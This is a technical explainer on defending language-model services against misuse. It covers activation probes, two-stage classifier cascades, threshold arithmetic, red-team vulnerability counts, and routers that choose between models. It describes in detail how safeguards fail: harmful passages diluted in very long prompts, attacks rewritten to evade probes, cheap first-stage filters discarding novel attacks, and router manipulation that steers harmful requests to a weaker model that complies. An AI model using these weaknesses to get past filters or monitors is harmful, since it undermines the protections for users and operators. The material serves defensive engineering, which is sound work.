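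One test of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. With a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two separate classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the Haiku classifier's, which suggests that a probe and a separate classifier miss partly different attacks. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's newer system runs a probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, for about 1% more computation.

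A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. If a router can send requests to any of five models, the operator needs five probes and has to test each one. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't obtain its activations, so they need a separate classifier for traffic through that model.

### Why probes failed on long inputs

The test on Claude Sonnet 4 used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens, then tested them on far longer prompts made up mostly of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

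Averaging explains most of this. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores +10 per token, ordinary text scores −2, and the probe flags any prompt with an average score above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, half of them harmful, the average is +4 and the probe flags it. If the same passage is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −2 and the prompt passes.

An attention probe is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens matter and giving them more weight in the average. Suppose it gives each harmful token about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the short prompt, the harmful passage has nearly all the weight. In the long prompt, it has only about 14% because there are so many ordinary tokens, and the average comes to −0.3. The attention probe in the experiment missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues at one point call this problem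 "overtriggering", which would mean false alarms, but their results show missed attacks.

Their remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

f = max_j(v₁ · y_j) + max_j(v₂ · y_j) + … + max_j(v_H · y_j)

Here y_j is the list of activations at token j after a small neural network has transformed it. Each v, called a head, is a list of learned weights, and different heads can learn to respond to different signs of harm. Each head contributes only its highest score in the prompt. In the example, a single head would give +10 for both prompts, because adding ordinary text can't lower the maximum.

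However, extra text can raise the maximum score. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a stray high score, a prompt of 100 tokens will almost never set off a false alarm, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens will about 59% of the time. The versions of MultiMax that Google DeepMind tested missed between 0% and 1.7% of long attacks, but flagged between 1.9% and 82.1% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the researchers also used the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which reduces the effect of a single stray token.

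| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
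| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the training hardware's memory. The window method did almost as well using only short training prompts. Google DeepMind chose it for further experiments and reports that the research informed the probes it now runs on Gemini.

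The probe with ten-token windows also made errors under distribution shifts other than long prompts. It missed 26.3% of the harmful multi-turn conversations and 42.5% of the attacks that another language model had rewritten to avoid detection. Flash missed 13.5% and 20.7%, respectively, so the probe still missed about twice as many despite reading the answering model's activations.

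## Setting thresholds in a chain of filters

An operator can run a probe that takes little compute on all traffic and send only suspicious cases to a more accurate language model. How well this works depends on the thresholds, because the language model never receives a case that scores too low on the probe.

### Recall and cost of two stages

Suppose the first filter escalates every case that scores above its threshold, and the second filter then decides whether to block it. The cascade stops a harmful case only if both filters flag it, so its recall is

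R = R₁ × R₂

where R₁ is the share of all harmful cases that the first filter escalates and R₂ is the share of those escalated cases that the second filter blocks. R₂ can't exceed 1, so R can't exceed R₁. If the first filter escalates 90% of harmful cases, even a perfect second filter leaves the other 10% unblocked.

False positive rates multiply in the same way, which is the main reason to use a cascade. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. The first filter escalates 95 of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones (9,990). The second filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Together they stop about 86 harmful requests and wrongly block about 100 harmless ones. If the first filter instead blocked everything it escalates, it would stop 95 harmful requests but wrongly block 9,990 harmless ones.

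The average cost per request is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each filter once and e is the share of all traffic that the first filter escalates. Cunningham and colleagues report figures that allow a check. In their first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433 = 77% of it, the same share that they report.

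Harmful requests are rare, so e is nearly the same as the first filter's false positive rate. Lowering the first threshold raises both R₁ and e, so the operator pays for more escalations. In the cascade above, doubling e to 20% would raise the total cost by only 23%, because the first stage accounts for most of it. If the first stage is a probe that costs almost nothing, doubling e nearly doubles the total cost, though from a much lower starting point.

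### When both filters make the same mistakes

R₂ is the second filter's recall on escalated cases, which may differ from its recall on all harmful cases. Suppose each filter, tested alone, catches 90 of 100 harmful cases. If their misses are independent, the second filter catches 81 of the 90 cases it receives, and R is 81%. If both miss the same ten cases, the second filter catches all 90, and R is 90%. If they have no misses in common, the second filter misses ten of the 90, and R is 80%. In general, if S is the second filter's recall when tested alone, R lies between R₁ + S − 1 and the smaller of R₁ and S.

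In a cascade, misses that the filters share therefore do less damage than independent misses. The reverse is true in a system where either of two filters can block a request on its own.

A cascade blocks more harmless requests when its filters share false alarms. Suppose the first filter flags 10% of harmless requests and the second, tested alone, flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the cascade blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. If the first filter flags every harmless request that the second flags, the cascade blocks 1%, so it still saves computation but blocks as many harmless requests as the second filter alone. Such overlap is a realistic worry because any filter may flag a student's question about nerve agents.

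Companies rarely publish the figures needed to calculate R. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which documents the safeguards for a programming model, gives results for each stage of a cascade against misuse in hacking. Like the company's biology cascade, it runs a topic classifier first and then a reasoning model. The first stage is easier because the classifier only has to recognise the subject, not tell an attacker from a defender.

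OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. The reasoning model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged and 88.8% of the answers. Multiplying these rates by 90% gives 70% and 80%, but these aren't the cascade's recall, R, because OpenAI tested the two stages on different data. It tested the topic classifier on a representative sample of ordinary traffic and counted all security content, most of which may be harmless. It tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version. The topic classifier may catch well over 90% of harmful content if that content is plainly about security, or less if attackers disguise the subject. To find R, OpenAI would have to run one set of harmful cases through both stages.

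A high-recall policy can produce many false alarms. On the same hard test set, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers that the reasoning model flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content. It also paid for 3,526 hours of red-teaming, but this focused on the reasoning model, so it provides little evidence about what the topic classifier lets through.

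### Anthropic's two cascades

In Anthropic's first cascade, both stages are exchange classifiers. The second is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 with extra training, and the first is a smaller internal model. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage's threshold so that this stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone. They set the first stage's threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of attacks in the company's red-teaming data.

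The single exchange classifier cost 5.4 times as much as the cascade. Part of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which on its own cost a third as much as the old one, leaving a factor of 1.8 for the cascade design. The cost formula gives a larger factor, 1 / 0.433 = 2.3, so either the published figures are heavily rounded or a cascade has running costs that the formula leaves out.

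In Anthropic's later production system, the first stage is a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

These are raw scores, not yet converted into probabilities. If the probe gives an exchange +3 and the classifier gives it −1, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = +1.2. With a refusal threshold of 0, the system would refuse this exchange, although the classifier alone would have passed it. An ordinary cascade discards the first stage's score once it has escalated a case. The formula for recall still applies to the production system, with R₂ as the recall of the combined score on escalated exchanges.

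Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier make partly different errors. On a stored collection of attacks, the average of the two did substantially better than either one alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for that comparison using the same attacks they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

With a first stage that needs almost no compute, the system uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first cascade used 43.3%, or 7.9 times as much as the system, which agrees with the reported reduction of roughly 8 times. The system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier.

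| System | Computation (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system's refusal rate was about 40% higher than the two-stage cascade's. Anthropic measured the two rates in different periods, so a change in what users asked may explain some of the difference. The 0.050% rate comes from a month-long trial on live traffic in December 2025.

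### One vulnerability against five

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. Its rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries is lower than the cascade's 0.009, but these rates are based on one vulnerability and five, respectively.

Suppose the two systems were equally easy to break. The production system received 198,000 of the 767,000 queries, or 26%, so each of the six vulnerabilities had a 26% chance of turning up there. The probability that at most one did is

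0.74⁶ + 6 × 0.26 × 0.74⁵ = 0.51

Two equally robust systems would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the production system about half the time. For the production system against the old pair of classifiers, which had 13 vulnerabilities, the figure is still about 15%. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 queries, and a split that favourable would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The newer systems are probably harder to break than the old pair, but these data aren't enough to rank them against each other.

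The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats queries as independent, but a red-teamer who finds a promising approach will try many variants of it. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across the questions. The five vulnerabilities in the table don't include those attacks.

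### Trusting the probe at both extremes

In Anthropic's cascades, the first stage can clear a case but can't block one without the second stage. Kramár and colleagues tested a rule for Gemini that lets the probe do both. It uses a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂ on the probe's score:

- At or below τ₁, the prompt passes.
- Between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides.
- At or above τ₂, the system flags the prompt without asking the language model.

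Recall then has two parts:

R = H + M × L

where H is the share of harmful prompts at or above τ₂, M is the share between the thresholds, and L is the language model's recall on the prompts in between. For example, say 60 of 100 harmful prompts score above τ₂, 35 fall in between and 5 score below τ₁. If the language model catches 30 of the 35, recall is 90%. In an ordinary cascade, the language model would also have judged the 60 high-scoring prompts, and if it had missed 6 of them, recall would have been 84%. Recall can't exceed 95% under either rule, because 5 prompts score below τ₁.

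The disadvantage is that nothing corrects the probe's false alarms above τ₂. If 0.05% of 100,000 harmless requests a day score that high, the service wrongly flags 50 of them.

Kramár and colleagues compared systems on a weighted average of error rates. They gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss rate, and 25 times the weight of the false positive rate on harmless security questions. On this measure, the probe with ten-token windows had an error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than either alone. It sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

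The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so Kramár and colleagues advise caution about which system is more accurate. The saving is clearer, because even if the cascade is only as accurate as Flash, it sends fewer than one prompt in ten to Flash.

The rule relies on the probe being right when its score is extreme. The attention probe described earlier missed 87.9% of very long attacks, while Flash missed 6.1%. If an operator had used that probe's threshold as τ₁, the cascade would have missed at least 87.9% of these attacks, because Flash would never have received the ones the probe missed.

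### Predicting where the larger filter would do better

A filter can be confident and wrong, so its uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which cases need a better filter. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a separate component to choose those cases. They used two guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or harmful. The smaller, Llama-Guard-3-1B, has about one billion parameters, and the larger, Llama-Guard-3-8B, has about eight billion.

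The paper measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a public test set, the small guard scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect selector, which used the large guard only where it was right and the small guard was wrong, would have scored 0.81 while using the large guard's verdict on 5.09% of cases. It would have beaten the large guard because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. In one case that needed the large guard, the small guard wrongly flagged an exchange about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the large guard passed it.

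No real system can select perfectly, since that requires knowing the right answers in advance. SafeRoute instead trains a small neural network on labelled examples to predict, from the small guard's activations, which cases need the large guard. Its predictions had an average F1 score of 0.50 across six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a simpler rule that escalates a case when the small guard is uncertain. The simpler rule amounts to using the large guard whenever the small guard's probability of harm is between about 0.11 and 0.89, much like the two-threshold rule for Gemini. It performs worse because the large guard isn't necessarily more likely to be right when the small guard is uncertain.

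With s for the share of harmful cases that SafeRoute sends to the large guard, recall is

R = s × L + (1 − s) × K

where L is the large guard's recall on the cases it receives and K is the small guard's recall on the rest. A harmful case that the small guard would have passed with confidence can still reach the large guard, so the small guard's recall no longer limits R. The selector can fail instead. Lee and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on how well its training examples represent the cases in use, and that it has no information about what the large guard knows. They tried adding the large guard's own activations, which made the selector more accurate but slower than simply running the large guard on everything.

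### How a first stage can lose what the second one has

An expensive filter is often worth its price because it recognises kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. A cheap filter in front of it can remove that advantage, as *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) showed with attacks on websites. These attacks are web requests rather than chatbot prompts, but the filters are arranged the same way. A fast model reads all traffic and escalates suspicious requests to a slow tier, which may be a large language model or a human analyst.

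The researchers removed one family of attacks at a time from everything used to train the filters or set their thresholds. They then measured what share of that family's attacks the fast tier escalated when it was allowed to escalate 5% of harmless traffic. The fast tier uses Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Jev escalated 99% of the attacks in one held-out family, path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside a website's public folder.

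Each request to Jev costs money, so an operator might put a cheaper filter first and send Jev only the most suspicious 20% of traffic. When the researchers did this with an n-gram model, which looks at short sequences of characters, the share of path traversal attacks that reached the slow tier fell from 99% to 19%. With ModernBERT, a small language model they had trained on the other attack families, the share was 79%. Jev was the same in all three tests, so the drops came from the filters discarding attacks that it would have escalated.

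Tests on familiar attacks would not have revealed the problem. When the training data included path traversal, the n-gram model on its own escalated 97.3% of these attacks and ModernBERT escalated 99.8%. When path traversal was held out, the n-gram model escalated only 2.1% of the same attacks and ModernBERT 55.4%. Across ten training runs on the same data, ModernBERT escalated between 50% and 81% of the held-out attacks, although it caught at least 98.4% of the familiar ones in every run.

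Escalating only uncertain cases would still have missed many of these attacks. ModernBERT gave between 37% and 60% of them a probability below 0.05, depending on the run, so a two-threshold rule with its lower threshold at 0.05 would have let those attacks pass.

A first stage that doesn't learn from attack examples can have different gaps. The researchers also put the OWASP Core Rule Set, a widely used collection of hand-written rules, in front of Jev. This cascade escalated 97% of path traversal attacks and at least 89% of every other held-out family, but only 73% of 423 recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It did worst on attacks that bypass a login, escalating 29% of them. These attacks often look like normal use of a website, and the rule set gave 80% of them a score of zero.

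Jev's maker hasn't disclosed its training data, which may include these public attack families, so the 99% may overstate how well Jev handles a new kind of attack. The ModernBERT cascade used only one training run. Neither point changes the finding that a first stage can discard attacks the second would have escalated. The percentages are upper limits on what the whole system catches, because the slow tier still has to recognise each attack it receives.

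### A procedure for setting the thresholds

The steps below are for a first filter that escalates cases and a second filter that blocks them. They put recall before cost.

1. Collect labelled harmful cases from every category the policy covers and a large sample of ordinary traffic. Include long inputs and conversations of several turns. Keep at least one category of harm out of the training and tuning of the first filter. Score every case with both filters, including those that the first would discard.

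2. Work out the recall that the first filter needs. If the cascade must catch 90% of harmful cases and the second filter blocks 95% of those it receives, the first has to escalate at least 0.90 / 0.95 = 94.7%.

3. Set the first threshold separately for each category, then use the lowest of the results. To miss at most a share α of similar cases on average, take the k-th lowest score among n harmful cases, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. With 199 cases and α at 5%, this is the tenth-lowest score. The calculation holds only for cases like those in the sample. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that a related rule, meant to miss at most 5% of attacks, missed 65% of path traversal when they applied it to ModernBERT with that family held out.

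4. Count the share e of ordinary traffic that scores above the threshold, and calculate c₁ + e × c₂. If the cost is too high, look for a better first filter or a cheaper second one. Raising the threshold would also save money, but it would lower the maximum recall of the whole cascade.

5. Set the second threshold using only escalated cases. If the service may refuse 0.1% of ordinary traffic and e is 8%, the second filter may block 0.1 / 8 = 1.25% of the ordinary requests it receives. Then measure its recall at that threshold. If it falls short of the 95% assumed in step 2, lower the first threshold and repeat, allow more refusals, or improve the second filter.

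6. Consider an upper threshold, above which the first filter blocks cases by itself. Kramár and colleagues describe an efficient way to find both of the first filter's thresholds. It starts by sending every case to the language model, then hands cases to the probe from the two ends of its score range, always taking the end that adds fewer errors for each call saved. Because this method minimises an average error, it can push the lower threshold up and sacrifice a rare category of harm. Keep the lower threshold at or below the value from step 3.

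7. Run the finished cascade on new cases, including the category held out in step 1, and run the second filter alone on the same cases. List the harmful cases that the second filter blocks alone and the cascade misses. If they cluster in one category, language or input length, add such cases to the first filter's training data or send that traffic directly to the second filter.

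## Choosing which models may answer

When a filter misses a harmful request, the router chooses which model receives it, and that choice affects whether the request is answered. In the earlier example, the large model answered two of ten such requests and the small model answered eight. Developers usually train routers to save money without lowering answer quality.

### What a router learns to predict

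A developer trains a router on past requests, together with some measure of how well different models answered them. RouteLLM, a set of open-source routers from 2024, learned from about 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Its developers added 120,000 examples with GPT-4 as the judge. From this data, each router learned to estimate the probability that a strong, expensive model would give a better answer than a weak, cheap one. It picks the strong model if

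P(strong model wins | request) ≥ α

where α is a threshold set by the operator. Raising α sends more requests to the weak model and saves money.

Other developers have every model in the pool answer every training request. They grade the answers, record their lengths, and train the router to predict each model's quality and cost. These predictions are the Q and C in the earlier routing formula.

With either method, a router learns about harm only if the votes or grades reflect it. One RouteLLM router uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to estimate the chances that the strong model wins, that the two tie and that the weak model wins. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which these are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the router compares only the first with α. Suppose that both models refuse a prohibited request. Neither answer is better, so the estimates might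 be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and with α at 0.2 the weak model gets the request. This does no harm if the weak model refuses, but the router will probably treat similar requests the same way, including some that the weak model would answer. If the weak model answers and the strong one refuses, a voter who wanted the information may prefer the weak model's reply.

A harmful request can also be short and simply worded, like the easy requests that a router learns to send to the cheap model.

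### Where harmful requests went

The DSC (Diverse, Simple, and Categorized) benchmark tests how routers treat different kinds of requests. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, first posted in April 2025, used it on three RouteLLM routers and two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. The harmful requests came from a set of 50 in AdvBench, a public collection. The table compares these requests with single-operation arithmetic problems.

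| Router | Models it chose between | Simple arithmetic sent to strong model | Harmful requests sent to strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (RouteLLM) | GPT-4o and a small open model | 100% | 4% |
| BERT (RouteLLM) | GPT-4o and a small open model | 98% | 8% |
| Language model (RouteLLM) | GPT-4o and a small open model | 100% | 48% |
| Meta router (Amazon) | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 70% | 69.3% |
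| Anthropic router (Amazon) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 10% |

Four of the five routers sent most harmful requests to the weaker model. Difficulty does not seem to have been the main reason, because the RouteLLM routers sent nearly all the arithmetic problems to GPT-4o even though the small models could solve them equally well. These routers seem to have sorted requests largely by subject.

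The training data may explain this, since 45 of the 48 harmful requests that the matrix factorisation router sent to the weak model closely resembled training examples. But according to the paper, harmful examples in the training data mostly favoured the strong model, which is hard to reconcile with the router's choices.

Mistral-7B, the weak model in the safety test, complied with every harmful request, both in plain form and under two published attack methods. GPT-4o refused every plain request and resisted one attack method, but complied with 60% of requests under the other.

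For plain requests, the pipeline's attack success rate is therefore the share of requests that the router sends to Mistral-7B, which is 96% with the matrix factorisation router, 92% with BERT and 52% with the language-model router. Choosing between the two models at random would have given about 50%, and always using GPT-4o would have given 0%.

Fifty requests is a small sample, and the shares depend on α, but estimates from two RouteLLM routers on a larger set support the same conclusion. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran four of the RouteLLM routers on 250 harmful prompts and three sets of ordinary questions. The matrix factorisation router's median estimate of the strong model's chance of winning was 0.10 on the harmful prompts and between 0.16 and 0.26 on the ordinary sets. For the BERT router, the figures were 0.42 and 0.51 to 0.59. With either router, an operator who chose α to send half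 of ordinary traffic to the strong model would therefore send it less than half of the harmful prompts. The other two routers showed no consistent difference.

### Small and large models in 2026

Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so the gap between them is weak evidence about current models. Developers now sell models in several sizes, and the small ones have become much more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports that its new small model scored 1,620 on a test of professional knowledge work, compared with 735 for its predecessor and 1,840 for the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

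Even a small model may know enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest, Luna. OpenAI treats all three as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and adapts the safeguards to each model. When it released new versions of Sol and Luna in August, OpenAI gave them the same set of safeguards as the July models.

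Safeguards can still differ within a model family. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, Haiku 5.5 has the same biology safeguards as Sonnet 5.5 but looser cybersecurity safeguards, which allow more defensive work but still block penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). If a service routes between the two models, whether a user gets help with defensive work may depend on how difficult the router rates the question. This breaks a promise of equal treatment, though it doesn't necessarily break a content ban.

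Newer models aren't always safer either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, rates its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on the company's standard safety tests, and that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8 on similar tests.

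An operator who wants to put models such as Luna and Sol in one pool needs to know how often the same attack succeeds against each of them, measured with the service's own filters and system prompt in place. The operator can't get these rates from risk categories or lists of safeguards.

### When users influence the choice

Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe three kinds of harm that an attacker can cause by manipulating a router:

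- Cost escalation sends simple requests to the expensive model, so the operator pays more for answers that are no better.
- Quality hijacking sends difficult requests to the weak model, so users get worse answers.
- Safety bypass sends harmful requests to a model that is less likely to refuse them.

For the first two, the researchers assume an attacker who tampers with other people's requests on the way to the service. In a safety bypass, the user is the attacker.

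They tested four RouteLLM routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. With α set so that each model received half of the requests, manipulation caused the routers to send GPT-4o 86% to 99% of the mathematics questions meant for Mixtral, depending on the router. Manipulation that sent questions to Mixtral instead cut the matrix factorisation router's score on the mathematics questions from 38 to 15 out of 100.

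To test safety bypass, the researchers used the 250 harmful prompts, most of which already contained an attack on the answering model. Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% of them and GPT-4o to 10.4%. After the manipulation, the matrix factorisation router sent 96.2% of prompts to Mixtral, and the whole system's rate of harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. The path-weighted formula gives almost the same result, 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% = 73.5%. For the other three routers, the most effective manipulation raised the rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

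Having all four routers vote didn't help, because manipulations that worked on one router often worked on others. The researchers instead trained a detector, also called RerouteGuard, that checks each request before the router receives it. They trained it on pairs of requests, each either normal or manipulated. A small language model converts each request into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses the two lists to predict whether the requests are of the same kind. Training also moves the lists for requests of the same kind closer together and the others further apart.

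The detector compares each new request with four requests known to be normal. If it judges the new request different from at least three of them, it blocks it. This takes about 0.009 seconds, less than any of the four routers takes to choose a model.

When the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on single requests, without comparisons, it wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal questions in two of the test sets. RerouteGuard caught almost all manipulated requests in every set, and the paper gives its average false positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Even a 2.5% rate would mean 2,500 false alarms a day for a service that receives 100,000 harmless requests daily. RerouteGuard also wrongly flagged about 4% of a separate set of 11,421 difficult but normal questions, the kind for which a router is most likely to need the strong model.

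Attackers who knew the inner workings of both the router and the detector still succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases. The detection tests also used ordinary questions that the attacker wanted to send to the expensive model, not the harmful prompts from the safety-bypass experiment. The results are therefore good evidence that RerouteGuard can stop attackers from running up the operator's bill, but weak evidence that it can stop safety bypasses.

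Cascades in which the cheap model answers first have a similar weakness. Sun, Chen and Li (2026) showed this in *When Efficiency Backfires* by manipulating the decision to stop early or call a stronger model.

### Admitting only models that pass the same bar

An operator can make the router's choice matter less for safety by admitting only models that meet the same safety standard. The router can then choose among them on cost and quality. Abbas and colleagues propose this order for whole systems. Among the systems that stay within their fixed limits on severe harm, they choose the one with the highest net value

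U − λ · C

where U is the average value of correct answers per request and λ converts costs into the same units. C covers computing, retries, human review and the expected cost of failures that have a reasonable price, such as a mistaken refund, but not severe harms.

Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost would favour systems that do very little very cheaply. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1. A system that costs $0.01 per request and answers 20% of requests correctly has a ratio of 20, while one that costs $0.10 per request and answers 90% correctly has a ratio of 9. Subtracting cost gives net values of $0.19 and $0.80 per request, so the second system ranks higher, as an operator would want.

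A user may be able to steer requests to the weakest model in a pool, so the operator should test every model on the full set of hostile requests, including those the router would normally send elsewhere.

If a model fails none of n independent tests, the operator can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate on similar requests is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure. Doing this for each of five models in each of four categories of harm would take 5 × 4 × 300 = 6,000 tests. Even then, a user who can try several models may get a harmful answer more often than they would from any single model, as with retrying on refusal.

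Operators can test models on ordinary requests as well as hostile ones. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated how often the model would behave unsafely in conversations representative of real traffic. An operator could require every model in the pool to pass both kinds of test.

The main drawback of a common standard is that it excludes cheap models that fail it. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per request and handles 70% of traffic, while a large model costs 10 units and handles the rest. The average cost is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units. If the small model fails the test and the large one handles everything, the average rises to 10. Replacing the small model with a mid-sized one that passes and costs 3 units gives an average of 5.1. The operator could also put a stricter filter in front of the small model and test the combination again.

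Abbas and colleagues want the limits on severe harm to be the same for everyone, including users who pay less, for whom operators may be tempted to set a lower standard. They accept that a service may give paying customers faster or more convenient answers.

Approval should cover a specific version of a model, not every model sold under the same name. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates involving GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 alone.

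### Routing on severity as well as difficulty

Models held to a common standard still differ, and a wrong answer to an easy request can have serious consequences. Abbas and colleagues therefore want a router to consider how serious a failure would be as well as how likely it is. They also want the system to be able to call a stronger model after the first has answered, for example if a checker finds the evidence inadequate.

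If a failure has a price, the operator can add its expected cost to the cost of the answer. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.01 per request and fails 2% of the time, and a strong one costs $0.05 and fails 0.2% of the time. If a failure costs $5, the expected totals are $0.11 for the cheap model and $0.06 for the strong one, so the strong model is the better choice. If a failure costs only $0.50, the totals are $0.02 and $0.051, and the cheap model is better.

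Safety needs to be predicted separately from usefulness, because the models that give the most useful answers may not be the safest. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open models with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters. Foundation-Sec-8B, a model specialised in security, ranked first for safe behaviour and ninth for usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B, more than three times as large, ranked ninth for safe behaviour and fourth for usefulness.

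The best limit on answer length also differed between usefulness and security. Qwen3-Coder-30B's usefulness score rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the researchers raised the limit to about 4,000 tokens. Its security score peaked at a limit of 120 tokens, where its usefulness score was 40.5%. A correct solution to a mathematics problem usually has to be longer than a refusal.

Their router, SCRouter, chooses a model and a length limit together. For each combination, it predicts the chance π that the answer will finish within the limit. It then estimates usefulness and security separately as

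Q = π · F + (1 − π) · T

where F is the predicted quality of a finished answer and T that of one cut short. Suppose π is 0.3. If a finished answer has a usefulness of 0.9 and one cut short has 0.1, the estimate is 0.34. If the security values are 0.8 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.87, because cutting an answer short rarely makes it less safe.

A small classifier then estimates the probability w that the request is a matter of security, and SCRouter combines the two estimates:

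Q = (1 − w) · Q_usefulness + w · Q_security

Suppose model A has a usefulness of 0.8 and a security of 0.3, and model B has 0.6 and 0.9. For an ordinary request with the security weight w at 0.05, A scores higher, 0.775 to 0.615. For a harmful request with w at 0.9, B scores higher, 0.87 to 0.35. If the classifier underestimates the danger of the harmful request and sets w at 0.2, A scores higher again, 0.70 to 0.66.

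Like other routers, SCRouter then weighs this combined quality against cost. If B costs 0.8, A costs 0.1 and the operator gives quality and cost equal weight, SCRouter picks A even when w is 0.9, because A's final score is 0.125 and B's is 0.035. An operator who wants a firm limit therefore has to set it before the router makes this trade-off.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested SCRouter on SCRouterBench, a new benchmark of 38,869 requests. Each of the 12 models answered every request under 12 length settings. The researchers scored each router on a scale from 0% for choosing at random to 100% for always making the best choice, averaged over a range of costs. SCRouter scored 60.9%, compared with 48.0% for the best existing router. Most of the improvement came from security requests, where the scores were 72.0% and 39.1%. On usefulness, they were 52.9% and 49.4%. SCRouter's overall score fell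 to 49.9% when it used one quality estimate for both purposes.

"Security" has a broad meaning here, and these percentages aren't attack success rates. Harmful requests, cybersecurity risks and attempts to override a model's instructions make up 7,000 of the 18,987 security requests, or 37%. The rest test things like stereotyping, privacy and the fairness of income predictions, so a model's overall security rank doesn't show how well it refuses to help with chemical weapons.

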